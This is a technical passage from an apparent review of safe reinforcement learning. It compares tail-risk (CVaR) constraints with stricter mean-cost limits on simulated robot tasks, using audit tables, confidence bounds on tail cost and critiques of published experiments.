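| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
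| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

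No entry meets the tail bound, and the worst tenth of episodes incur costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine entries also exceed the limit on mean cost, by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so their high tail costs are not evidence that a policy can meet the mean limit and still have rare disasters. The audit does not establish why these entries exceed the mean limit, but the switch to mean actions, discounted training targets and unfinished training could all have contributed.

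CPO on PointGoal1, the example in the opening section, is the only entry with a mean cost within the budget and a tail far above it. In a later experiment by Tetteh and Fleming, SAC-Lagrangian showed the same pattern on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. Its mean cost was 8 and its tail average was 76. The CPO and SAC-Lagrangian policies both earned very little return. In the high-return entries on PointGoal1, the tail was only about two and a half times the mean.

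None of these algorithms was designed to bound the tail, so the audit is not evidence that tail constraints fail. Even an ideal algorithm for expected cost would usually fail this test. If taking risks earns reward, it uses its whole budget, and a mean cost of exactly 25 puts the tail average above 25 unless every episode has the same cost. The audit is useful for measuring how far the tail average exceeds the budget. It covers nine of the fifteen possible pairs of algorithm and task, with one to four runs each, and only PointGoal1 allows a comparison of all five algorithms.

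### How few episodes fill the tail

In a test of 100 episodes, the CVaR estimate at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the mean of the ten highest episode costs. If costs are exponentially distributed with a true CVaR of 25, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.3. An estimate of 22 is therefore weak evidence that a policy meets a limit of 25. Ruling out a true CVaR above 25 with 95% confidence would require an estimate below about 19.6, and this threshold depends on the costs being exponentially distributed.

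The same noise makes it risky to choose a policy and report its score from the same episodes. If ten policies all have a true CVaR of 25, the lowest of their ten estimates will be about 20 on average. A fair estimate for the chosen policy requires a second set of episodes.

Hou and colleagues calculate CVaR over the worst 5% of 20 test episodes, which is just the cost of the single worst episode. If episode costs are exponentially distributed, this estimate is on average 10% too low, and its standard deviation is about a third of the true value. If each episode has a 5% chance of disaster, 36% of 20-episode tests will contain no disasters.

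Of the 175 policies trained with seven methods, 18 met the limit on the mean but exceeded it in their worst episode. This is direct evidence that a policy can have high-cost episodes even when its mean is within the limit, though the experimenters designed this cost to spike occasionally. The policies that passed are harder to judge, because even if all 20 episodes are within the limit, the true share of episodes over it could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

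### Confidence bounds for an observed tail

Statisticians have derived bounds on the true CVaR that hold whatever the shape of the cost distribution, provided no cost can exceed $b$. Brown published the first in 2007. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived another, which was tighter in most of their experiments.

Their bound starts from the observed distribution of costs and makes it worse. With $n$ episodes and an error probability $\Delta$ of at most one half, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that the observed share of episodes at or below any cost exceeds the true share by at most

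$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\Delta)}{2n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\Delta$. The worst distribution that fits this condition moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the cheapest episodes to the highest possible cost $b$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha$, its CVaR is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,b + \frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon},$$

where the hat marks the average over the observed episodes. If $\varepsilon \ge \alpha$, the imaginary disasters fill the whole tail and the bound is simply $b$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this happens with any test of fewer than 150 episodes. For a task where each of 1,000 steps can cost 1, a test of 100 episodes therefore guarantees only that the CVaR is at most 1,000, even if every observed cost is zero.

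The 2019 paper stated that this upper bound does not depend on the highest possible cost. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound depends on the highest possible cost, $b$, but not on the lowest.

Brown's upper bound adds a margin to the ordinary estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + b\,\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\Delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

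Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution. Whole-number costs violate this requirement, but adding a tiny random amount to each cost would fix that. The bound's margin grows more slowly as the tail share $\alpha$ shrinks, so it needs fewer episodes when $\alpha$ is below about 0.07 and no episode has incurred a cost.

The next table gives the number of episodes needed to show with 95% confidence that the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is at most 25. For an observed CVaR of 20, the figures for Thomas and Learned-Miller assume that the lowest-cost episodes in the worst tenth have zero cost. If those episodes have a higher cost, slightly fewer episodes are needed.

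| Highest possible cost | No cost observed, Thomas and Learned-Miller | No cost observed, Brown | Observed CVaR 20, Thomas and Learned-Miller | Observed CVaR 20, Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 820 | 15,000 | 20,500 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 3,300 | 60,000 | 82,000 |
| 1,000 | 240,000 | 330,000 | 6 million | 8.2 million |

These numbers are partly an artefact of general-purpose bounds, but any bound that works for every distribution requires many test episodes. If one episode in 400 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the worst tenth averages exactly 25, and a slightly higher disaster rate breaks the tail bound. A tester needs about 1,200 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such disaster. With a highest possible cost of 100, the corresponding number is about 120.

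A simpler argument comes close to this minimum. Since any threshold $\eta$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a value at or above the true CVaR, the tester can fix one before the test, say $\eta = 10$. The tail bound holds if the average overshoot above 10 is at most 1.5. If about 2,000 test episodes all cost 10 or less, the tester can conclude this with 95% confidence, even when a single episode can cost 1,000. These episodes take two million simulated steps, twice as many as Tetteh and Fleming used for most of their training runs in the later experiments, but far fewer than the table suggests. A few test episodes costing more than 10 would raise the required number.

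Showing that a policy violates the bound takes much less data. If ten out of 100 episodes have a cost of 100, the true share of such episodes is at least 5.5% with 95% confidence. The worst tenth therefore averages at least 55, more than twice the budget. A test of 100 episodes can reveal large violations like those in the audit, but is far too small to certify compliance without assumptions about the tail.

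Some costs, such as the output of a learned harm model, have no upper limit. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a one-sided bound for this case, provided that high costs become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. The bound uses this assumption about the tail in place of a maximum cost.

Newer work addresses policies that are tested under different conditions from those they are used in. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using another that is close to it, and recovers the result of Thomas and Learned-Miller as a special case. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies similar bounds to planning with incomplete information. If the share of a robot's episodes at or below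 some cost differs by one percentage point between simulation and reality, its real CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ could be higher than its simulated CVaR by a tenth of the maximum cost. With a maximum of 1,000, that is 100, or four times the budget.

### What papers on CVaR constraints report

The next table lists the evidence that several papers give about safety after or during training.

| Method and source | Data | Reported evidence |
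|---|---|---|
| CPPO, Ying and colleagues | On-policy | Average return, with and without disturbances; no separate cost |
| TRC, *TRC* | On-policy | Mean hazard entries, and a CVaR from the Gaussian formula |
| SRCPO, Kim and colleagues | Mostly recent, with some reuse | Mean cost, plus the spread of 500 episode costs on one task |
| ResCarry, Zhou and colleagues | On-policy | Share of episodes with a hazard, and the critic's tail estimate |
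| CPPO as rebuilt by Hou and colleagues | On-policy | Mean cost per step, and the worst of 20 episodes |
| SDAC, Kim, Lee and Oh | Off-policy | Mean cost and violations during training |
| SL-SAC, Keswani and colleagues | Off-policy | Mean cost over 30 episodes |
| VIA, He and colleagues | Off-policy | Mean cost and collisions |
| WCSAC, Yang | Off-policy | Observed CVaR over 300 episodes |
| ORAC, McCarthy and colleagues | Off-policy | Mean cost and observed CVaR over 100 episodes per run |

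None of the original papers on the on-policy methods in this table compares an observed CVaR of episode cost with the budget. The closest is a test by Hou and colleagues, who rebuilt CPPO, but the tail in that test consists of one episode. The two clear examples of good practice are both off-policy. SL-SAC's training loop computes the CVaR of recent episode costs at every multiplier update, but its main results give only means, so the omission is not due to a lack of data.

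Papers on QCPO, Canary and SteinGate report how often episodes exceed the budget, but a low rate does not confirm that a policy meets the tail bound. Two single-run tests by Tetteh and Fleming illustrate how a policy can exceed the budget less often than another and still have a higher CVaR. They trained their off-policy method on PointGoal1 with fewer hazards than usual. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within the budget and the CVaR was 41. With two, 94% were within the budget but the CVaR was 116, so the six over-budget episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

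### Observed tails in the ORAC experiments

McCarthy and colleagues trained ORAC, WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian on easier versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They used 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, and lengthened the simulated time steps to speed up training. They trained ten runs per method for five million steps and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. Their version of WCSAC used a quantile critic and the linear form of the risk measure from SRCPO.

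The equations use $\alpha$ for both the tail share and the confidence level. The reported CVaR is higher at 0.25 than at 0.5, so 0.25 must mean the worst quarter of episodes. The table shows the observed CVaR at the same tail share used in training.

| Task | $\alpha$ | WCSAC, return | WCSAC, CVaR | ORAC, return | ORAC, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 34.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
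| PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 32.8 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 13.9 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 11.2 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

On average, ORAC met the bound in three of four cases and WCSAC in one. The largest excess was 27%, which is small compared with the multiples in the audit. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost, averaged 15.5 overall and 31 over the worst quarter. Both tail-constrained methods cut the worst-quarter average by about two thirds and kept more than 90% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. This is good evidence that a tail constraint can work on a navigation task, at least for moderate tail shares. It does not contradict the audit, which used longer episodes and the worst tenth.

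Some of the ten ORAC policies almost certainly exceeded the budget, since the average was 10.0 with a spread of 2.9. McCarthy and colleagues do not report how many did. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are smaller than the spreads.

The next experiment used a tail share of 0.05. In CityLearn, a simulated building, the agent controls heating and a battery for a month while power cuts occur at random. The cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature, with a budget of 720. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the average cost was 700 for WCSAC, 703 for ORAC and 861 for SAC-Lagrangian. If the reported spreads of 39 for WCSAC and 26 for ORAC are standard deviations across runs, perhaps a quarter of the policies from these two tail-constrained methods were over the budget. SAC-Lagrangian earned the highest reward, at −606, compared with −1,299 for ORAC and −1,418 for WCSAC.

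In a small maze, the route determines the exact tail of the cost distribution, so checking the bound involves no sampling error. The short route costs 20 if a hidden guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long route always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, just within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 20. SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short route. ORAC learned the long route in all ten runs, and WCSAC in six. When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, ORAC learned the long route in eight runs and WCSAC in three.

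McCarthy and colleagues found that risk-averse agents in this maze could get stuck and take neither route. An agent that never reaches a costly square passes any test of its costs, so reporting CVaR without the return would make this failure look like a success.

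## Tail constraints against stricter limits on average cost

McCarthy and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 10, whether it limited the mean cost or the CVaR. CVaR is never below the mean, so the tail constraint was stricter and would be expected to produce lower tail costs. Users of PPO-Lagrangian or CPO could also tighten their constraint by lowering the mean limit from 25 to, say, 5, without adding a threshold, quantile critic or Gaussian formula.

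For non-negative costs, the CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$, so a low enough limit on the mean always enforces the tail constraint. At $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a mean limit of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for the frequency of failures. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.1, then at most 10% of episodes contain an unsafe step. However, a policy can meet the 10% target and still violate the limit on the expected count. If it takes 100 unsafe steps in 5% of its episodes and none in the rest, its expected count is 5, well above 0.1.

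Enforcing the tail bound through a stricter mean limit can lower the best achievable reward but never raise it, because every policy that meets the mean limit of 2.5 also meets the tail bound of 25. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result, that constraining the probability of a violation directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than constraining cumulative cost. A lower mean limit may still work better in practice, because deep methods constrain an estimate of the tail, and errors in that estimate may do more harm than the cruder constraint.

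### Two policies that no mean limit can separate

Suppose only two policies are available. Policy A, the 90/10 policy again, has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Policy B has a cost of 20 in every episode.

| Policy | Mean cost | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 20 |

A tail bound of 25 admits only policy B. No limit on average cost can do the same, because any limit low enough to exclude policy A (below 10) also excludes B. If A earns more reward than B, every average-cost limit of 10 or above selects A.

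If B earns more, it is the best choice under a mean limit of 20. Lowering the limit to 15 makes the tail worse, because the best option is then to choose between the two policies by tossing a fair coin before each episode. The mean falls to 15, but the CVaR rises from 20 to 60. Jung and colleagues motivate QCPO with a similar choice between two paths, where the one with the lower average cost has the longer upper tail.

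In the maze used by McCarthy and colleagues, whether a lower mean limit would be enough depends on how often a guard appears. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7 and the long route always costs 4, so a mean limit of 4.5 would allow only the long route. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the short route's mean cost drops to 3.8, so any mean limit that allows the long route also allows the short one. ORAC and WCSAC still learned the long route in some runs, although both methods are off-policy and the maze is tiny.

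Even when a lower limit on average cost satisfies a tail constraint, it can greatly reduce the reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move right ends both. If damage may never exceed 5, which is the strictest possible tail constraint, the best policy moves left exactly five times. If only the mean damage is limited to 5, the paper's optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward of 5, but damage in the worst tenth of episodes averages 17.6. Lowering that average to 5 would require a mean limit of about 1.2, which would also cut the average reward to about 1.2.

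Part of this contrast depends on whether the policy can remember how many moves it has made. A policy that counts them could stop after five under either constraint, but a mean constraint does not favour it over the random policy.

### When the tail follows the mean

A tail constraint and a stricter limit on average cost are interchangeable if the tail average rises with the mean across all the policies that training can reach. Suppose policies differ only in how often they crash, and each crash incurs a cost of 100 and ends the episode. As long as at most 10% of episodes end in a crash, the worst tenth of episodes contains all the cost. The CVaR is then ten times the mean, so a tail bound of 25 is equivalent to a mean limit of 2.5. For exponentially distributed costs, the CVaR is 3.3 times the mean, and the equivalent mean limit is 7.6.

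At $\alpha = 0.1$, this ratio is always between 1 and 10, with policies A and B at the two extremes. A limit on mean cost has to be low enough for the reachable policy with the highest ratio, so it unnecessarily rejects steadier policies when the ratio varies widely among reachable policies.

For trained policies, Tetteh and Fleming report the ratio of mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes to mean cost over all episodes. On four navigation tasks, it ranged from 5.4 to 9.5 for SAC-Lagrangian and from 4 to about 10 for OQ-SAC, their off-policy method with a tail penalty. Both methods had ratios close to 10 on PointPush1, so almost all the cost there came from the worst tenth of episodes, and the mean cost was already a measure of the tail.

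Using a lower mean limit instead of a CVaR constraint should also reduce noise, although only modestly in the cost estimate. With exponential costs and 20 episodes, the relative standard deviation is 22% for the mean and 30% for the CVaR. For policy A, the mean is noisier, at 67% compared with 35% for the CVaR. The policy gradient probably benefits more, because a mean constraint uses every episode and an ordinary cost critic.

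### Tail estimates that only choose a mean limit

Some tail-aware methods cannot reach any policy that a suitable mean limit would miss. ResCarry, for example, uses its tail estimate only to set the multiplier on mean cost. Suppose that such training ends at a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C].$$

No policy with the same or lower mean cost can earn more reward than the trained policy, because it would score higher on this expression. The trained policy is therefore also the best under a mean limit equal to its own mean cost. This is even plainer for EVO, whose constraint is a mean limit minus a margin.

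These methods still use the tail estimate to find a suitable mean limit during training, which saves a search over several values. But if A earns more reward than B, they cannot settle on B, and neither can PPO-Lagrangian. CVaR-CPO, SRCPO and TRC can, because their policy updates depend on more than the mean cost. Even TRC's Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 63 for A and 20 for B.

### TRC against lower limits for CPO

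TRC and CPO are a good pair for comparing constraints because they use the same trust-region update. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh acknowledge that different types of constraint are hard to compare. They tested CPO and the Lagrangian baseline TRPO-L with three limits on mean cost, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 per step, but tested TRC with only one limit on tail cost, 0.025.

The TRC paper also plots final reward against total hazard entries during training for the point robot's goal task, with a separate mark for each mean limit. TRC is closer to the corner with high reward and few entries than all six settings of the two mean-constrained methods. This is the most direct published evidence that an on-policy tail constraint can beat a stricter mean limit.

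It has two weaknesses. The plot counts entries during training, which do not measure the final policy's tail. The range of limits was also too narrow. At the tail share of 0.125, a mean limit of 0.005 still allows a CVaR of 0.04, and guaranteeing 0.025 would take a mean limit of about 0.003. TRC's own final policies averaged 0.002 to 0.004 entries per step, so the sweep probably stopped before the mean-constrained methods had to be as cautious as TRC was. (The limits apply to the smoothed training cost, so the two scales match only roughly.)

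The final results suggest that TRC acted largely as a stricter limit on average cost. CPO averaged five to seven times as many entries as TRC, but its reported CVaR was only about three times as high. TRC's ratio of CVaR to mean was therefore higher than CPO's on all three simulated robots. Fewer entries tend to raise this ratio, so the tail term may still have helped, but these results provide no evidence that TRC narrowed the cost distribution.

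### Stronger constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of strengthening the constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 runs with one seed per configuration.

| Constraint family | Runs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | 13 | A critic predicts the worst violation still to come, and multipliers or a gate put safety ahead of reward where the prediction is high |
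| Budget in the state | 4 | The policy sees the unspent share of its budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once it has overspent |
| Tail-driven multiplier | 12 | An ordinary cost critic guides the policy, and the tail of the last ten episodes sets the multiplier |
| Quantile critic | 9 | The policy's penalty is the average of the highest predicted costs |

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return approached zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the families with a multiplier, only settings with $\lambda$ near zero kept a high return, and their mean cost far exceeded the budget of 25. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were run, return stayed near zero at every setting and the CVaR was between 200 and 420.

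None of these runs simply lowered the limit on mean cost. The tail-driven multiplier comes closest because it changes only the weight on mean cost, though one variant also replays high-cost steps more often. It performed about as well as the quantile critic, so the type of constraint made no visible difference on these tasks.

It is odd that policies with almost no return still have such high-cost episodes. A robot that starts clear of the hazards on PointGoal1 can meet the tail bound by standing still. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of other navigation policies show that the highest-cost episodes accumulate cost over long stretches, which would fit a robot that has stopped pursuing goals but has not learned to leave a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the task requires the robot to go, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

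Training length may matter too. Their main experiments trained for at most one million steps. SteinGate trained for ten million steps and kept almost all episodes of a point robot's goal task within the same budget while still earning reward.

The main experiments also compare OQ-SAC with two mean-constrained methods on four navigation tasks. OQ-SAC did not have the lowest CVaR on any task. On PointPush1 its CVaR was 204, compared with 76 for SAC-Lagrangian, and neither method earned any return.

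### Lower mean limits for running robots

Lowering the limit on mean cost did work on two running tasks. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 25, 10 and 5 on mean cost, then tested each policy against a tail bound of 25. The table shows the highest return among the policies that passed, along with results for OQ-SAC and a variant that penalises the average of all 16 predicted cost quantiles instead of the highest four.

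| Method | Seeds | HalfCheetah, return | Hopper, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC, tail penalty | 3 | 2,868 | 877 |
| OQ-SAC, mean penalty | 3 | 2,948 | 1,246 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower limit | 1 | 1,693 (limit 10) | 1,000 (limit 5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, lower limit | 1 | No policy passed | 1,319 (limit 5) |

The PPO-Lagrangian row is the only on-policy evidence here. On Hopper, a limit of 5 on average cost produced a policy that met the tail bound and had a higher return than OQ-SAC's average. But this was a single run using the best of three limits, and OQ-SAC's returns varied by 556 between seeds.

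None of the three limits was enough on HalfCheetah. In the main experiments, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 548 on this task, with a limit of 25. When an algorithm exceeds its limit by this much, lowering the limit may change little.

The two versions of OQ-SAC allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same code, exploration method and fixed multiplier. Both met the tail bound with every seed. The mean version had a higher average return on both tasks, although on HalfCheetah it also trained for twice as many steps.

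But these tasks are poorly suited to comparing a mean penalty with a tail penalty. The only cost is 1 for each step above a speed limit, and a robot can stay below the limit throughout. The HalfCheetah policies receive about 3 units of reward per step and a penalty of 25 for each speeding step, so speeding is not worthwhile under either penalty. The final policies have almost no cost in any episode, so the mean and the CVaR are both close to zero.

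### The frequency of safe, high-return episodes

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast between running and navigation to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. On HalfCheetah, every episode stayed within the budget, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes did, with a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

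This explanation is partly circular. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy can meet the tail bound only if at least 90% of its episodes are within the budget, so the high frequency of safe episodes is part of what needs explaining. The return of the safe episodes is more informative because it indicates whether safety and reward are compatible. But in tasks with random layouts, the safe episodes may simply be the ones with easy layouts.

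Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one seed and the same multiplier of 0.06 throughout.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

Across the runs with one, four and eight hazards, return hardly changed, but the tail cost rose more than fourfold. The run with two hazards learned nothing useful, which shows how much a single seed can distort the pattern. No setting met the tail bound, but the one-hazard policy was close, and a higher multiplier might have brought it within the bound.

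The larger problem, which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, is that the type of task and the type of cost changed together. On every running task, at least one method controlled the tail, but no method did so on any navigation task. The running robots directly control their only source of cost, while the navigation robots face new layouts and, on some tasks, moving obstacles. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters.

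### BCPPO's penalty for disagreement

BCPPO, by Hou and colleagues, keeps a mean-cost constraint and adds a penalty for actions whose cost is uncertain. It trains five cost critics on the same targets, but each starts with different weights and leaves out a random fifth of the samples. For each state and action, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critics' predictions measures how much the predictions differ.

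The name comes from Louis Bachelier's option-pricing formula of 1900, which gives the average amount by which a Gaussian variable exceeds a reference level. BCPPO treats the critics' predictions as Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and sets the reference level at $\mu + c_0\sigma$. The mean then cancels, leaving

$$\text{penalty} = \sigma\,\big[\varphi(c_0) - c_0\,\Phi(-c_0)\big].$$

With the default $c_0$ of about 1.8, the bracketed term is 0.0145. A further weight of 0.15 reduces the penalty to about 0.2% of $\sigma$. Hou and colleagues note that using this coefficient to penalize disagreement directly would give an identical penalty, so the option formula only sets a constant.

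BCPPO adds the disagreement penalty to the cost advantage and multiplies the normalised total by $\lambda$, which responds to the mean cost, so the penalty has no effect when $\lambda$ is zero. $\lambda$ was positive in an average of 14% of logged updates across the main runs, but in only 0.1% on the Ant task.

Disagreement between critics also differs from tail risk. If an action causes a disaster 10% of the time and appears often in the critics' training data, all five critics will predict nearly the same average cost, however bad the disaster. A harmless action that the robot has rarely tried can produce strong disagreement. In a test with 15 trained policies, removing part of the training data increased disagreement in the missing region. But in a separate test, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the size of the critics' errors.

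Removing the penalty had mixed effects. In runs of 500,000 steps, the cost per step of the worst test episode fell from 0.41 to 0.36 on the button task, but rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on the push task and from 0.007 to 0.009 on Hopper. These changes are small compared with the variation between seeds. In practice, BCPPO is close to PPO with a well-regulated limit on mean cost.

### What the 175 runs compare

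Hou and colleagues trained seven methods on five tasks, with five seeds each and one million steps per run. They replaced the tasks' own costs with a small cost for large actions, plus a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the robot's observation vector had an unusually large norm. The spike makes rare high costs possible but does not represent a physical hazard.

The implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS came from OmniSafe, a public library, while those of the tail-aware PPO methods were new. This version of CPPO computes the cost advantage using only rollouts (batches of consecutive steps) whose total cost is in the top 5%, and gives them extra weight. QR PPO adds the highest outputs of a quantile critic to the cost advantage. WCSAC was a reproduction of the off-policy original.

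The table shows the return and mean cost per step on three tasks, with the cost of the worst of 20 test episodes in brackets. The limit on mean cost was 0.65 on the goal and button tasks and 0.016 on Hopper.

| Method | Goal, return | Goal, cost | Button, return | Button, cost | Hopper, return | Hopper, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.12 (0.17) | 15.3 | 0.15 (0.25) | 773 | 0.012 (0.013) |
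| CPPO | 17.1 | 0.02 (0.05) | 14.2 | 0.18 (0.28) | 607 | 0.008 (0.009) |
| QR PPO | 10.0 | 0.16 (0.35) | 18.6 | 0.27 (0.42) | 533 | 0.010 (0.011) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 1.46 (2.01) | 14.8 | 1.00 (1.35) | 3,498 | 0.089 (0.099) |
| CPO | 25.1 | 1.12 (1.70) | 20.4 | 1.05 (1.46) | 2,341 | 0.013 (0.015) |
| FOCOPS | 16.3 | 2.36 (3.46) | 10.0 | 1.61 (2.46) | 3,223 | 0.138 (0.180) |
| WCSAC | 0.0 | 0.01 (0.01) | −4.8 | 1.26 (1.38) | 3,129 | 0.010 (0.016) |

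On the goal task, CPPO's worst-episode cost was about a fortieth of PPO-Lagrangian's at a similar return, and its mean cost was about a seventieth. All three library methods exceeded the limit on mean cost on both navigation tasks in the table, while the three new PPO implementations were well below it. The comparison therefore mostly shows that one group of implementations controlled cost and the other did not, so it does not isolate the effect of the tail term. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the controllers or try several budgets.

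Hopper is more informative because CPO's average cost there was within the mean limit. Its average worst-episode cost was also within the limit, and its return was almost four times CPPO's. A mean constraint was evidently enough on this task, although CPO's return varied widely and the two methods came from different codebases. The remaining tasks add little evidence. On Ant, every method except WCSAC stayed below a quarter of the limit even in its worst episode, and on the push task no method had an average return above 0.72.

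BCPPO and CPPO are a better match, since they share a codebase and BCPPO is nearly a mean-constrained method. Tail weighting had no consistent advantage in this comparison. CPPO had lower costs on the goal task at the same return. BCPPO had slightly higher return and slightly lower cost on the button task, and higher return at a slightly higher cost on Hopper. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, and some CPPO runs on the button task also used different optimiser settings.

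### An earlier test of PPO with a CVaR constraint

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, made one of the few direct comparisons between PPO with a CVaR constraint and PPO-Lagrangian. Their own method, SIM, learns to imitate episodes with high reward and acceptable cost and to avoid the others. In the CVaR version, an episode with cost $C$ counts as good only if

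$$C + 0.8\,\sigma_C \le d,$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the collected episode costs and 0.8 is the Gaussian factor for $\alpha = 0.5$. With their usual limit of 18 and a standard deviation of 10, this is the same as lowering the limit on each episode from 18 to 10.

Hoang and colleagues also built a baseline called PPO-CVaR. On two tasks, its learning curves showed better performance than PPO-Lagrangian at a lower average cost. Any stricter constraint should lower the average cost, but the better performance is weak evidence that the CVaR constraint had some further benefit. They did not measure the tail of the cost distribution or run PPO-Lagrangian with a lower limit, so a stricter limit on average cost might have produced the same results.

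SIM starts training from a policy that PPO-Lagrangian trained with a looser limit of 28, because a strict limit from the beginning can keep the agent from discovering rewarding behaviour. A low limit on mean cost may therefore fail because it is imposed too early, and lowering it gradually might work.

### A comparison at equal return

None of these studies varied both types of limit with equal care. A fair experiment would use one PPO implementation and change only the constraint. It would train policies with mean limits from 25 down to 2.5 and with a similar range of tail limits. Both methods would get the same number of tuning runs and the same options for tightening the limit gradually. The tail limit must also vary because a method with a biased tail estimate may need a nominal limit of 15 to achieve a true CVaR of 25.

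Each final policy would then run on new layouts for enough episodes to measure the tail of its cost distribution. Plotting return against observed CVaR would give one curve per method, and the methods should be compared by their tail costs at the same return. Comparing policies trained with the same nominal limit would mainly show that one constraint was stricter.

A third method should use the tail only to set the multiplier and leave the ordinary cost advantage unchanged. If it matched the full tail constraint, the benefit would come from finding a suitable mean limit automatically. If the full constraint did better, that would be evidence that the tail gradient helps. The tasks should include one like the choice between A and B, where only a tail constraint can find the right policy, so that a failure there would suggest a problem with the algorithm.

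With six limits, three methods and five seeds, one task would take 90 training runs, about half as many as Hou and colleagues used.
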